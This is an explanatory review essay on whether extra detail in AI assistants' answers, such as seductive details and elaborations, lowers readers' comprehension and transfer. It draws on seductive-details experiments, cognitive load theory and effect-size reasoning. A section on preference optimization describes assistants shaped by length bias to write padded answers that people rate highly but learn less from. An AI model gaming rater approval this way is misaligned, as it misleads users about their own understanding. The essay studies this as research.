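# When extra detail in AI assistants' explanations harms users' understanding

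## What counts as extra detail, and what counts as understanding

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often write more than the user asked for. A reply to a simple question may open by praising the question, define a term or two, add a curious fact and close with a summary. Some of this helps, but educational psychologists have long found that extra material in a lesson can leave learners understanding less, and researchers have begun to ask whether assistants' answers do the same. The answer depends on what counts as extra detail and what counts as understanding. This section uses the question "Why does ice float on water?" to work through both.

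A short answer would be:

> When water freezes, its molecules lock into an open lattice, so the same mass fills more space. Ice is therefore less dense than liquid water, and a solid floats in a liquid denser than itself.

The standard explanation, given in HyperPhysics' *The Expansion of Water Upon Freezing*, is that water freezes into a hexagonal lattice with more space in it than the liquid has, which increases its volume by about 9%. An answer of this length comes close to what Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, call a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest response that raters still judge correct, clear and sufficient. They wrote such answers for YapBench, a benchmark that measures how much longer assistants' replies are. Under their rule, removing any word should make the answer incorrect or unclear.

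The rule suits the prompts in YapBench, which ask for things like a capital city or a one-line command. Borisov and colleagues revised or dropped items on which reviewers disagreed. The rule is harder to apply to a "why" question, because one reader could understand the answer without the lattice, while another doesn't know what density is. The short answer above is therefore minimal for a particular reader, say a curious adult who roughly remembers density from school. Extra detail is whatever an explanation contains beyond the minimal sufficient answer.

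### Five kinds of added material

Suppose an assistant adds five sentences to the short answer.

| Added sentence | Kind | Use to a reader who asked why ice floats |
|---|---|---|
| "Density is the mass in a given volume." | Needed background | Supplies a concept without which the answer makes no sense |
| "The same expansion bursts water pipes in winter." | Elaboration | Expands the main point with an example |
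| "In short, ice floats because it is less dense than water." | Redundancy | Repeats the answer |
| "An iceberg sank the *Titanic* in 1912." | Seductive detail | Interesting, but explains nothing about floating |
| "Great question!" | Filler | Contains no information about ice |

The definition of density follows USGS's *Snow-density measurement near Dunckley Pass, Colorado*. That sentence belongs in the minimal sufficient answer for a reader who does not know the concept. The summary, the *Titanic* and the praise are extraneous detail, meaning material that the reader does not need in order to understand or use the main point. The burst pipes are harder to classify. The example may be what helps the reader understand the expansion, or the reader may have understood it already, and nobody can tell which from the sentence alone.

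The *Titanic* is a plausible addition, and human teachers make it too. The MIT BLOSSOMS school lesson *Special Properties of Water* points out that without floating ice there would be no icebergs and the ship would not have sunk. *Mitigating the seductive details effect by topic and irrelevance signals* (Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues, 2025) gives three conditions for calling such a fact a seductive detail: it is interesting, it relates only loosely to the topic, and it does not help the learner reach the learning goal. The researchers applied all three when they wrote digressions on the uses of coral for a text on how coral reefs form, and they had 20 people rate each digression for interest beforehand. Under this definition, a dull digression is not a seductive detail, and neither is a striking fact that helps to explain the point.

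Researchers who sort real assistants' answers use similar categories. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) read 300 model answers and identified six categories: the minimal answer, additional helpful information, reasoning, conversational text, redundant text and irrelevant text. Their example of additional helpful information is a remark that Paris is a center of art and culture, added to an answer about the capital of France. That remark might help someone planning a holiday, but not someone filling in a quiz. Sorting takes judgment even with fixed definitions. When two of the researchers labelled the same 50 answers, their agreement was 0.764 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they disagreed most about what was redundant.

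Much of this difficulty goes away once we specify the reader and the purpose. The sentence on density is background for a nine-year-old but redundancy for a chemist, who already knows it. Purpose can change the category just as much. Someone who asks about ice because a pipe has burst wants the sentence on pipes most, and for a pupil writing about dangers to shipping, the *Titanic* is the main point.

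*HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset for training models to score answers, tells raters to judge verbosity against what the prompt asked for, so one answer can count as verbose and another of the same length as succinct. But an answer can get the top verbosity rating through either repetition or rich detail, and the rating alone does not show which. The scale also doesn't account for what the reader knows.

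### Four outcomes

"Understanding" is just as loose a word, and experiments that use it may be measuring quite different things. Four outcomes need separate tests.

Recall means remembering what the explanation stated. A reader can answer a recall question, such as "What structure do water molecules form when they freeze?", from one sentence. Comprehension means understanding how the content fits together. To answer "A litre of water freezes. What happens to its mass, volume and density?", the reader has to connect several statements (the mass stays the same and the volume grows, so the density falls). *Generating Causal Relations in Scientific Texts* makes this distinction, with some test items that a student can answer from a single sentence and others that require inferences across several.

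Transfer is the ability to apply what one has learned to a new problem. For ice, a transfer question might be, "If a substance is denser as a solid than as a liquid, would a lump of the solid float in the liquid?" It would sink. This is the usual case, since most substances become denser when they solidify, as Live Science's *Why does ice float?* notes. A reader who remembers only that solids float on their liquids will get this wrong. Another question could be what happens to an ice cube in a glass of alcohol, given that alcohol is less dense than ice. The ice cube also sinks, a demonstration that MIT BLOSSOMS suggests to teachers. To predict this, the reader must understand that floating depends on both densities, not on a special property of ice.

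Perceived understanding is the reader's own estimate, given in answer to a question such as "How well do you understand why ice floats, from 1 to 7?" It is by far the easiest of the four to collect, but a poor guide to the others. Researchers often measure its accuracy with gamma, a correlation between how well people think they understood various texts and how well they score on tests of them. Gamma runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval*, put the typical value across earlier studies at about 0.25 to 0.27. Excluding ties, a gamma of 0.26 means that a reader comparing two texts correctly picks the one they understood better about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

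Test scores can also diverge from each other. When Wesenberg and colleagues added their digressions to the coral text, transfer scores fell clearly, but recall scores did not change significantly. If they had tested only recall, they would have had little reason to think the digressions did harm. Other recent experiments separate the scores for similar reasons. In *When illustrations mislead*, for example, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored retention and inference separately and found that diagrams with a wrong mechanism lowered inference.

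### Cognitive load

Cognitive load theory, which John Sweller and other educational psychologists have developed since the 1980s, offers a reason why extra text might burden readers even if they can skip what they do not need.

The theory starts from working memory, where people hold and combine the information they are using. New information fades from it within about 15 to 20 seconds unless people rehearse it. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* recounts that psychologists first put its capacity at seven chunks, give or take two, and later revised that to about four. A chunk is anything a person already knows as a single unit.

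Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its presentation place on this store. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, distinguish two parts of it:

- Intrinsic load comes from the content, and depends on how many elements the reader must relate to one another at once. To follow the short answer on ice, a newcomer has to connect the lattice, mass, volume, density and the rule for floating. That is five elements, already near the limit. A chemist may retrieve the whole thing from long-term memory as one.
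- Extraneous load comes from the way someone presents the content. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, who borrow the idea to test AI models rather than people, illustrate it with a clearly stated math question and the same question surrounded by irrelevant text.

If the *Titanic* sentence comes between the points about the lattice and the density, the reader has to read it, work out that it explains nothing, and then return to the explanation. The working memory this takes is unavailable for the physics. How much this matters again depends on the reader. Sweller and colleagues point out that a fluent reader takes in the word "characteristics" as one element, whereas a person learning to read English must piece it together from many. They call measures of complexity that ignore knowledge "largely useless".

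Redundant material can also add load, contrary to the common belief that repetition is at worst harmless. Sweller and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment with a diagram of blood flowing through the heart and lungs. Learners who saw only the diagram did better than learners who also received a text describing the same flow, presumably because discovering that the two matched took effort. A one-line summary at the end of an answer is a much milder case, and the result may not apply to it.

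The evidence for the theory itself also has a weakness, which its developers acknowledge: many of the early experiments never measured load. Researchers used the theory to design a lesson and counted higher scores as support. The drop in scores when someone adds detail to a text is therefore better established than any particular explanation of what happens in the reader's mind.

### Effect sizes

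Experiments on extra detail typically give one group a plain explanation and another group a padded one, then compare average test scores. Because the tests differ from study to study, researchers convert the gap into an effect size. The most common is Cohen's d:

d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and "pooled" means that it combines the spread within both groups. Suppose 20 people read the short answer on ice and average 7 out of 10, while 20 others read a padded version and average 6. If the standard deviation is 2 in each group, then d = (7 − 6) / 2 = 0.5.

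Small samples tend to exaggerate effects slightly. Hedges' g corrects for this by multiplying d by 1 − 3 / (4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants (Lakens, 2013, *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*). With 40 readers, a d of 0.50 becomes a g of 0.49, so the difference is negligible for most purposes.

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens considers these labels arbitrary and prefers comparison with other effects in the literature. He also describes a more intuitive way to read d, as the chance that a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, that chance is about 56% for a d of 0.2, 64% for 0.5 and 71% for 0.8, compared with 50% for no effect. So even with a "large" effect, many readers of the padded version outscore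 readers of the plain one. Gallardo‐Gómez, Richardson and Dwan (2024), in *Standardized mean differences in meta‐analysis*, recommend translating an effect back into the units of a familiar test, which in the ice example is one question in ten.

### Preference optimization

Psychologists developed most of these ideas for textbooks and lessons. AI assistants differ in the process that shapes their explanations. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Developers then train it further on comparisons, in which a person, or another model standing in for one, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. In one common method, developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. In another, they adjust the assistant on the comparisons directly. Both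 methods are forms of preference optimization. They rely on choices between answers, and the person choosing does not normally take a test on the topic afterwards. If people pick the ice explanation that mentions the *Titanic* because it seems fuller or friendlier, the assistant becomes more likely to write that way, whether or not the explanation improves transfer. Borisov and colleagues review evidence that reward models and AI judges favor longer answers even when the added text makes them no better, a tendency known as length bias.

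### The argument

Put together, these pieces suggest an argument that preference optimization could be making assistants worse at explaining while making their explanations more popular. It has five premises:

1. Some extra detail lowers comprehension or transfer.
2. Readers do not reliably notice when it does.
3. Extra detail in AI-written answers has the same effect, and readers are no better at noticing it there.
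4. Preference training rewards detail of this kind.
5. Current assistants produce it.

If all five premises hold, people who ask assistants for explanations often understand less than they would have from a shorter answer, and their ratings would not reveal it. The premise about AI-written answers is based on the newest research. One early sign comes from an exploratory analysis in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), where explanations that AI judges rated highly gave learners no advantage over studying alone.

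Even if every premise is true in some sense, the argument could fail because "detail" could mean different things in different premises. Perhaps seductive details harm understanding in laboratory experiments, while assistants mostly add elaboration, which may help. Perhaps people choose longer answers because those answers contain more of what they need. The conclusion follows only if the material that harms readers is also what training rewards and assistants write. The following sections test each premise in turn, beginning with experiments on details that are interesting but irrelevant.

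## Interesting but irrelevant details and learning

The first premise of the argument, that some extra detail lowers comprehension or transfer, rests largely on experiments with seductive details, which are interesting but irrelevant. Before these experiments, the philosopher John Dewey warned in 1913 against adding attractive material to a dull lesson, because this doesn't make the topic itself more interesting, as Johnston recounts in *Effects of Seductive and Boring Details on Readers' Comprehension of Explanatory Texts* (2002).

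Psychologists began testing the idea about seventy years later. Wade and colleagues, for example, found that people who read a biographical text about Horatio Nelson recalled more of its interesting but unimportant sentences than of its main ideas. This did not show that the interesting sentences did harm, because everyone had read the same text and main ideas may be hard to remember for other reasons, such as being abstract. To show harm, researchers needed to compare two versions of a text, one with the details and one without.

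Garner, Gillingham and White made that comparison in 1989. They wrote a 162-word passage about insects, in three paragraphs that each opened with the main idea. They then made a second version by adding one interesting but irrelevant sentence to each paragraph. The sentence added to the paragraph on whether insects live alone or in families described how click beetles make a clicking noise as they flip themselves upright. The researchers asked graduate students to recall the really important information. Tislar and Steelman (2021), in *Inconsistent seduction*, report that 93% of those who read the plain version listed all the main ideas, compared with 43% of those who read the version with details. Psychologists call this kind of drop the seductive details effect.

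The same paper contained the first failure to replicate it. The added sentences did not affect how many main ideas seventh graders recalled. The students did worse only on a task about finer points, which was to match pictures of insects by features in the text. The details had not affected the graduate students' performance on that task.

### The lightning experiments

Most later work builds on Harp and Mayer's passage about lightning, which they used in four experiments in *How Seductive Details Do Their Damage* (1998). In about 550 words, the passage explained lightning as a chain of causes. Warm, moist air rises and condenses into a cloud. Raindrops and ice crystals fall, dragging air down with them, and the opposing airflows create electrical charges. Negative charges collect at the bottom of the cloud and move toward the ground in steps until they meet positive charges coming up from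 below. Current then flows along this path, and the return stroke produces the flash.

The seductive version had about 150 more words on what lightning does to people and things, such as the danger to swimmers. Johnston later wrote a revised version that included a story about a high school football player struck by lightning. The bolt tore a hole in his helmet and blew off his shoes, but he survived. The story is about lightning, but a reader could skip it and understand how lightning forms just as well.

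After reading, students wrote down everything they could remember and then answered problem-solving questions. One such question might be why a cloud produces no lightning. The passage does not give the answer, but a reader can work it out from the causal chain. In all four experiments, the students who had read the details recalled significantly fewer main ideas and came up with significantly fewer solutions.

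A more recent experiment with the same materials found that the added details reduced recall, but did not find a reliable effect on transfer. Kienitz, Krebs and Eitel (2023), in *Seductive details hamper learning even when they do not disrupt*, gave a German translation to 248 people, most of them students. Everyone had six and a half minutes to study 537 words and four explanatory drawings. Some people also saw five color photographs with captions about the consequences of lightning, which added 229 words. On a nine-point recall test, readers of the plain version averaged 2.56, while those who saw the details with no further guidance averaged 1.77, a difference of about half a standard deviation (d ≈ 0.5). On the transfer test, the two groups averaged 27.3 and 26.4 out of 41, which was not a statistically significant difference.

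### Three explanations

Harp and Mayer tested three explanations for why interesting but irrelevant details harm learning. For each one, they changed the passage in a way that should have reduced the harm if the explanation was right.

In the simplest explanation, which Harp and Mayer called distraction, irrelevant details draw attention away from the important sentences. If so, directing attention back to those sentences should help. Harp and Mayer highlighted the main ideas in one experiment and stated the learning objectives in another, but the details did as much harm as before.

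The details might also have disrupted the causal chain. A story about a football player between two steps could lead readers to remember separate events instead of one process. If so, numbering the steps and previewing them should have helped readers reconnect them, but this didn't reduce the harm either.

Harp and Mayer favored the diversion explanation, in which the details activate the wrong prior knowledge. A reader who meets several facts about the damage lightning does may take the passage to be about lightning's effects rather than its causes, and organize everything else around that idea. If so, the position of the details should matter, because early sentences shape how people interpret later ones. In their fourth experiment, they put all the details at the beginning or all at the end, and they report that early details made the effect worse and late ones reduced it. The harm from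 early details also counts against the disruption explanation, since details placed before the explanation of lightning don't interrupt its causal chain.

According to Johnston's account of the same experiment, details at the beginning did about as much harm as details scattered through the passage, which makes the evidence for diversion less clear. That evidence is mainly the improvement when the details came last, and the improvement may not be general. In *Effects of Seductive Details on Multimedia Learning* (2014), 78 Chinese middle school pupils studied a lesson on the economy of a US state, and those without seductive details recalled more main ideas than those who saw such details first or last.

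Johnston also objected that Harp and Mayer could not rule out distraction because they had never measured attention. He added that all three processes could operate together. He showed people the text one sentence at a time and recorded how long they spent on each. On the sentences around the details, readers of the seductive version took 301 milliseconds per syllable, compared with 362 for readers of the plain version. Readers of the seductive version seem to have hurried through the explanation, although the difference was not quite statistically significant when he compared readers (p = 0.08). The difference disappeared in a second experiment, where people expected only to recognize statements from the text and read faster throughout.

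Kienitz and colleagues tried to separate diversion from disruption by changing the instructions. Readers told that the photographs and captions were irrelevant and would not be on the test averaged 2.48 on recall, almost as high as readers who never saw them. Readers told that the captions dealt with a separate topic, which should have stopped them from trying to connect the captions to the main passage, averaged 2.09, not significantly better than the 1.77 of readers given no guidance. Readers given no guidance also rated the details as more relevant than warned readers did, and people who thought the details more relevant tended to spend more of their time on them and recall less of the explanation. These results fit diversion better than disruption. But the warning came with a red frame around the main passage, which may also have helped, and the study had little chance of detecting a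 modest benefit from the separate-topic instruction.

### Details in plain text

Photographs and captions are not much like a typical chat answer. The closest match is the text-based lesson in Abercrombie's *Transfer effects of adding seductive details to case-based instruction* (2013), which taught 108 aspiring teachers how to write effective feedback for pupils. One group read the lesson without an example, another read it with a description of a classroom case, and a third read it with the same kind of case plus interesting but extraneous details. An assistant might well produce something like the third version if a new teacher asked how to give good feedback.

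All three groups did equally well on retention. The group whose case contained seductive details did worse on transfer than the group with the plainer case (d = 0.64). If scores are normally distributed, the average reader of the case with seductive details scored at about the 26th percentile of the plainer-case group. A retention test alone would have missed this effect, both here and in the coral reef study by Wesenberg and colleagues.

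The estimate of 0.64 is imprecise, though, because each group had about 36 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.1. A follow-up, *The impact of seductive details and signaling on analogical transfer* (2019), gives the finding some support. In it, 73 preservice teachers learned the same principles and then read a narrative case, and seductive details lowered transfer by d = 0.51. Highlighting the key text did not reduce the harm, as Harp and Mayer had also found.

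Neither result shows whether the details did harm because they were interesting or because they made the text longer. To test this, Johnston used a text on lightning and one on the life cycle of white dwarf stars, and added a third version of each in which dull details of the same length replaced the seductive ones. The dull lightning text included, for instance, the detail that skyscrapers are the tallest objects in cities. The plain texts had about 640 words each, and the longer versions had just over 900. Groups of students had rated the details for interest beforehand, and Johnston rewrote those that were not rated clearly interesting or clearly dull.

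The 122 students in the analysis recalled about 28% of the core content after reading a plain text, 24% after one with dull details and 20% after one with seductive details. The drop from the plain text to the seductive one was about 0.7 standard deviations (d). Taken at face value, about half of that drop came from the extra length and half from the details being interesting, but this split is uncertain. When Johnston compared readers, the difference between the plain and dull texts was not significant, and the difference between the dull and seductive texts was borderline (p = 0.051).

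In his second experiment, the dull details did as much harm as the interesting ones. Students judged whether statements had appeared in the text. When a statement had not appeared, students who had read the plain version were right 91% of the time, while those who had read the version with dull details or the one with interesting details were right about 83% of the time.

Whether extra details harm learning because they are interesting or because they add length matters a great deal for a theory of interest. It matters less to someone using an assistant, because a fun fact also makes the answer longer, so the reader is exposed to both effects.

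### How large the effect is

Meta-analyses average the results of many experiments. Rey (2012) covered 39 studies, and Sundararajan and Adesope (2020), in *Keep it Coherent*, covered 58 papers with 7,521 participants. The most recent, a 2026 conference paper titled *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, combines 177 effect sizes from 50 studies. The table gives their main results, with the first two as Tislar and Steelman report them. The last column shows the percentile an average reader of the version with details would reach among readers of the version without them, again assuming normally distributed scores. If the details had no effect, this would be the 50th percentile.

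| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Drop in standard deviations | Percentile of the average reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rey | Recall | 0.30 | 38th |
| Rey | Transfer | 0.48 | 32nd |
| Rey, details in text only | Recall | 0.27 | 39th |
| Rey, details in text only | Transfer | 0.65 | 26th |
| Sundararajan and Adesope | Recall, in studies that tested only recall | 0.37 | 36th |
| Sundararajan and Adesope | Recall and transfer, in studies that tested both | 0.41 | 34th |
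| *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements* | All learning outcomes | 0.16 | 44th |

In the example of the ten-question test about ice, with a standard deviation of 2, the 2026 estimate (g = −0.16) would mean a drop of about a third of a question in the average reader's score. Rey's estimate for transfer would mean a drop of about one question. Sundararajan and Adesope also found six results from studies that tested only transfer. These showed an average gain of 0.46 with seductive details, but the gain was not significant.

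Several things could explain why the newest average is less than half of some earlier ones, including differences in the materials studied. In Rey's analysis, irrelevant illustrations lowered recall by 0.95 standard deviations, while details that were neither text nor illustrations lowered it by only 0.10, so an average depends heavily on which kinds of detail the studies used.

Support for the effect has also been weaker in recent studies. In 2019 the journal *Applied Cognitive Psychology* published a special issue of 11 papers on it. Tislar and Steelman counted five that supported the effect, two that found a benefit from seductive details, two that found no effect and two that did not test it directly. One of the studies that did not find the effect used the lightning materials.

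The earlier averages may also be too high because of publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish significant results more often than null ones. A small study reaches significance only if its estimate is large, so this bias inflates the average most when studies are small. In the 2026 analysis, the effect size did vary with sample size. That analysis also uses about three and a half results per study, while Sundararajan and Adesope used little more than one per paper, so it may include weaker results that a single figure per study would leave out.

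The two analyses differ on which outcomes drop most. Rey found a larger drop in transfer than in recall. In the 2026 analysis, the drop was largest for comprehension, followed by recall and then transfer. Some of the difference may come from labeling, because a question that requires an inference from several sentences could count as comprehension in one study and transfer in another.

The 2026 figure is probably the best available estimate of the average effect, but the effect varies considerably across conditions. In Sundararajan and Adesope's data, seductive details did more harm on paper than on screens, and more when they appeared next to a relevant diagram, according to Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning*. Rey found larger effects when learners had limited time. An effect well above 0.16 would not be surprising for a text with a vivid story in the middle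 of a causal explanation.

The 2026 analysis also identifies extraneous cognitive load as the main reason seductive details lower scores, in line with cognitive load theory. Kienitz and colleagues tested this explanation with their lightning materials and found no significant effect, so researchers still don't agree on the mechanism.

### Evidence against a general effect

Of Rey's 39 studies, 11 supported the effect, 13 had mixed results and 15 did not support it. This count exaggerates the disagreement, since a small study can easily miss a real effect of moderate size. But Tislar and Steelman list problems with the older materials that a larger sample would not fix. Adding details made the insect passage nearly 40% longer. Tislar and Steelman also found no earlier study that reported the reading level of the details separately from the main text's, so some details may have done harm because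 they were hard to read. Some researchers also used details that were relevant to the topic, or added them to texts that were already interesting.

Tislar and Steelman designed their own experiment to avoid these problems. They recruited 132 undergraduates for a lesson on plate tectonics and excluded 22 who had studied geology or a related field. The main text had 987 words. One version added 458 words of dull details, and another added 464 words of interesting details at the same reading level. A separate group of 55 people had already rated the sentences for interest and importance. About half of the students also received a list of learning objectives.

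Among students without objectives, interesting details did not significantly harm recall or transfer. Those who read dull details scored higher on transfer than those who read no details (4.4 against 3.7 out of 5). But among students with objectives, those who read interesting details averaged 3.4 on transfer, compared with 4.1 for those who read no details (d = 0.72). Recall showed a similar pattern. Tislar and Steelman had predicted the opposite, since objectives should help readers see which sentences to ignore.

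The experiment is weaker evidence against the effect than its careful design suggests. Students averaged 9 out of 10 on the recall test, which left little room for details to lower their scores, and each of the six groups had only about 20 people. Raters found the interesting details only somewhat more interesting than the main text. Tislar and Steelman wonder whether the details were seductive enough, and whether some of the dull ones helped readers by giving context. Still, they removed several of the suspected confounds and did not find consistent harm, which makes a rule against every interesting aside hard to defend.

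The effect of seductive details also seems to depend on the load on the reader. In a 2011 experiment by Park and colleagues, learners under low cognitive load did better with seductive details than without them, perhaps because they had working memory to spare. Perceptual load, the demand that a display places on the senses, may have the opposite influence. In *Does high perceptual load assist in reducing the seductive details effect?* (2021), seductive details lowered recall and conceptual understanding for learners under low perceptual load but made no difference under high perceptual load. A crowded display may leave people with too little attention to take in the details.

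Another argument for seductive details is that people enjoy them. In Harp and Mayer's 1997 lightning experiment, readers who saw the details learned less but reported more emotional interest. That interest could be worth a small loss on a test if it kept people reading or made a subject less intimidating. Adesope raises this possibility in the university's account of the meta-analysis, which gives the example of a joke that eases anxiety about math. At the time, he and his colleagues were still investigating whether such benefits make up for the lost learning.

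There is also little evidence from ordinary teaching. Tislar and Steelman note that the few studies outside the laboratory have not found the effect. One of these, a 2019 classroom study by Maloy and colleagues, found no overall difference between learners with and without seductive details.

### From lessons to chat answers

These experiments closely resemble chat answers in some ways. People often ask an assistant about a topic because they know little about it, and a good reply to a "why" question is often a short causal explanation, like the lightning passage. The proportion of added text can also be similar: Harp and Mayer's details made their passage about 27% longer, and the sentence on the *Titanic* makes the 35-word answer about ice 20% longer. But nobody knows whether adding seven words to a very short answer does proportionally as much harm as adding 150 to a long passage. The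 reader of the short answer has far less to hold in mind.

Few experiments vary the amount of detail. In *Seductive Details*, Sundararajan (2018) gave 169 people none, a quarter, half or all of a set of details. Prior knowledge predicted how much they learned, whatever amount of detail they received.

Seductive details may do more harm in chat answers than in lessons, because someone can read a chat answer in a minute. Most of the experiments in the 2020 meta-analysis used sessions of 6 to 12 minutes. *Seductive details*, a Learning and the Brain commentary for teachers, concludes from the same analysis that these details are a bigger problem in very brief lessons than in ordinary classes. But people read chat answers on screens, where the harm in the analysis was smaller than on paper.

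People who use assistants also have their own reason for reading, which might protect them, since someone who wants to know why ice floats can see that the *Titanic* does not explain it. The experiments only partly support this. Harp and Mayer found that learning objectives did not reduce the harm, and Tislar and Steelman found harm only when students had objectives. Kienitz and colleagues found that an explicit warning that the details were irrelevant did help. Assistants seldom label added facts this way, and readers may reasonably assume that everything in a reply is there to answer their question.

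The test conditions differ more from those of using an assistant. Johnston's readers could not return to an earlier sentence, and Kienitz and colleagues' readers had a time limit. Both groups then had to write what they remembered without the text. An assistant's user can reread the answer, skip a paragraph or ask a follow-up question, and often needs the information only while it is on the screen. Poorer recall may therefore matter little to such a user. Poorer transfer is more serious, because someone who has misunderstood an explanation may apply it wrongly even with the text in view. But researchers have rarely tested readers under conditions like those of an assistant's user.

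Finally, most of these researchers chose details that they expected to be useless to the learner. Experiments with details about football players and click beetles therefore do not show whether a relevant example, such as the burst pipes in the answer about ice, would help or hinder a reader.

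## When relevant detail helps and when it hurts

Much of the detail assistants add is relevant to the question, like the sentence on burst pipes in the answer about ice. The argument about assistants therefore also depends on whether relevant detail can harm understanding.

Textbook writers usually assume that relevant detail helps. An example makes an abstract idea concrete, and a reason gives the reader something to remember the idea by. Experiments support this assumption for some readers and some purposes. In other cases, relevant detail takes up time without improving understanding, and occasionally it reduces it.

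### Summaries and full chapters

Reder and Anderson (1980), in *A comparison of texts and their summaries*, compared college textbook chapters with summaries of their main points. The chapters had about 5,000 words and the summaries about 1,000, according to a popular book quoted in the blog post *Would you learn more from this post if it were longer?* (2012). Students had the same 20 to 30 minutes with either version.

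The students who read summaries did better both on questions taken directly from the text and on questions that required them to combine several facts. They kept their advantage after 20 minutes, a week, and 6 to 12 months. They were also better at learning new material on the same subject, which was Reder and Anderson's test of transfer.

Time explains part of the summaries' advantage. At 200 words a minute, a student can read a 5,000-word chapter once in 25 minutes, or its summary five times. But the summaries still produced better results when Reder and Anderson underlined the main points in the full chapters, which should have shown readers where to spend their time. In a 1982 follow-up, they controlled how long people studied the main points, and people who also read the details still remembered those points less well.

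These results are weaker evidence against elaboration than they seem, because the summaries worded the main points differently from the chapters. Some of the summaries' benefit may have come from simpler sentences. Four other early studies kept the wording identical and tended to find that elaborations improved memory for the main ideas. However, three of those four tested readers in the same session as the reading, so they provide little evidence about what people remember days later.

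Richard Mayer and colleagues found that brevity helped with much shorter material. In *When Less Is More* (1996), college students learned how lightning forms from a few simple illustrations with short captions. They recalled the steps and solved transfer problems at least as well as students given a full passage of several hundred words. Adding text back to the captions made the summary less effective, but so did removing either the captions or the illustrations. The summary therefore had to be short and still contain each step of the process in words and pictures.

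### Reading at one's own pace

In all these early comparisons, the experimenters decided how long people read, whereas someone reading a chat answer can take as long as they like. Three later experiments with undergraduates at Kent State University come closer to that situation. The researchers took passages from psychology textbooks, removed any seductive details, and asked five graduate students and professors which sentences conveyed main ideas. They kept the 12 sentences with the most agreement and added a few transitions to make a short version. This cut one passage, on human memory, from 1,078 words to 185.

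The cut sentences were typical of a helpful explanation. One compared short-term memory to the documents open on a computer screen, and others described how a swimmer who has learned freestyle never forgets it. Each student read one version at their own pace and took tests two days later.

Across the three experiments, the elaborations made almost no difference to memory for the main ideas in this passage (d = −0.08, 95% CI −0.34 to 0.17). Comprehension scores were slightly higher with the full text (d = 0.20, 95% CI −0.05 to 0.46), but this could be chance. Most of that difference came from the third experiment, in which students read on paper and could highlight and take notes. There the full text improved comprehension by about half a standard deviation. The comprehension test was not very reliable, and students always took it after the memory test.

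The clearest effect was on reading time. In the second experiment, students spent an average of 7.6 minutes on the full text and 3.5 on the short one. The short version was about a sixth as long but took nearly half as much time, so its readers must have read each sentence more slowly or more often. The extra attention they gave to the main ideas may have made up for the lack of examples.

Students didn't learn very much from either version. They recalled about 32% of the main ideas, compared with 18% for people who had read nothing. Elaborations might matter more when people reread a text several times, as they do when studying for an exam.

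The second experiment also included an open-book test, which is closer to how people use an assistant. Students answered questions about the main ideas with the text in front of them, scoring 86% with the short version and 73% with the full version. Only 33 students took this test, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result suggests that elaboration can make an answer harder to find even when readers don't have to rely on memory. The researchers also asked 29 other students to highlight the main ideas in the full text, with no time limit. The students found only 57% of them. Users do something similar when they scan a long reply for the sentence that answers their question.

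### Why an example might help or fail

The psychologist Walter Kintsch's theory of reading may explain how one added detail can strengthen a main idea while another competes with it. According to the theory, people process a text about one sentence at a time. The most strongly connected ideas stay in working memory while the reader takes in the next sentence, and the more often an idea is processed, the easier it becomes to recall.

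Suppose someone reads that water expands when it freezes, and then that this expansion bursts pipes. If they keep the expansion in mind while reading about the pipes, they process it twice and connect it to something familiar. Thinking of a burst pipe may later remind them of the expansion. But examples are usually more concrete and familiar than the ideas they illustrate, so the reader may start thinking about plumbing instead. The example then doesn't help them remember the expansion. If the two ideas remain separate in memory, they may even recall the pipes instead of the expansion.

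This suggests that an elaboration should help most when readers need the main idea to make sense of the elaboration. Experiments with single sentences partly support this. People are more likely to remember that the man who comforted a child was short if the sentence adds that he looked the child in the eye, because his height then matters. But in other experiments, people recalled facts about equally well with and without an explanation of their causes. A detail can therefore be relevant to an idea without helping people remember it.

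### Instructions for someone who wants to act

People often ask an assistant how to do something they want to do immediately. The best evidence on such requests comes from tests of computer manuals in the 1980s. In 1986, Reder, Charney and Morgan compared short and long manuals on the commands for operating an IBM personal computer. Readers who knew beforehand which tasks they would carry out did better with the short manual, while those who didn't know did better with the long one. People need help to see what each command is for unless they have a definite task and can pick out what it requires.

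In a second experiment, the researchers separated two types of elaboration. Examples of correctly typed commands helped people carry out the tasks, but explanations of the underlying concepts and of when a command might be useful did not. If these results apply to assistants, someone who asks how to rename a file needs an example with a real file name more than a paragraph on how operating systems store files.

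John Carroll and colleagues at IBM took this approach further with what they called the minimal manual. They had seen that people learning to use word processors skipped the introductions, tried things out and got stuck on their own mistakes. Their manual, which they tested in 1987, dropped most of the overviews and previews and started with real tasks. It was about half as long as the commercial manual, and people who used it learned the basics in about 40% less time.

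To make the minimal manual, Carroll's team cut material but also added more help with recognizing and undoing errors, and they invited readers to work out some steps themselves. The experiment compared two complete designs, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the cuts, although the manual is sometimes taken as proof that shorter is better. The experiment does show that writers can choose details by what a reader will need while doing the task. A warning about a common error may be more useful than any background, even though the reader did not ask for it.

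### Readers who already know the subject

Explanations that help a beginner can slow down an expert. This is an example of what educational psychologists call the redundancy effect. People learn less when a lesson repeats information they already know or can get from another part of the lesson, as with the diagram of the heart and its matching text.

Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller studied the second case in the late 1990s with trade apprentices learning to read electrical diagrams. Beginners learned more when the diagrams had written explanations next to the relevant parts. As the apprentices gained experience, this advantage shrank, and eventually they did better with the diagram alone. Kalyuga and others later named this the expertise reversal effect. They also found it with other kinds of support, such as worked examples, which help novices, but people who already know the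 method can benefit more from solving problems.

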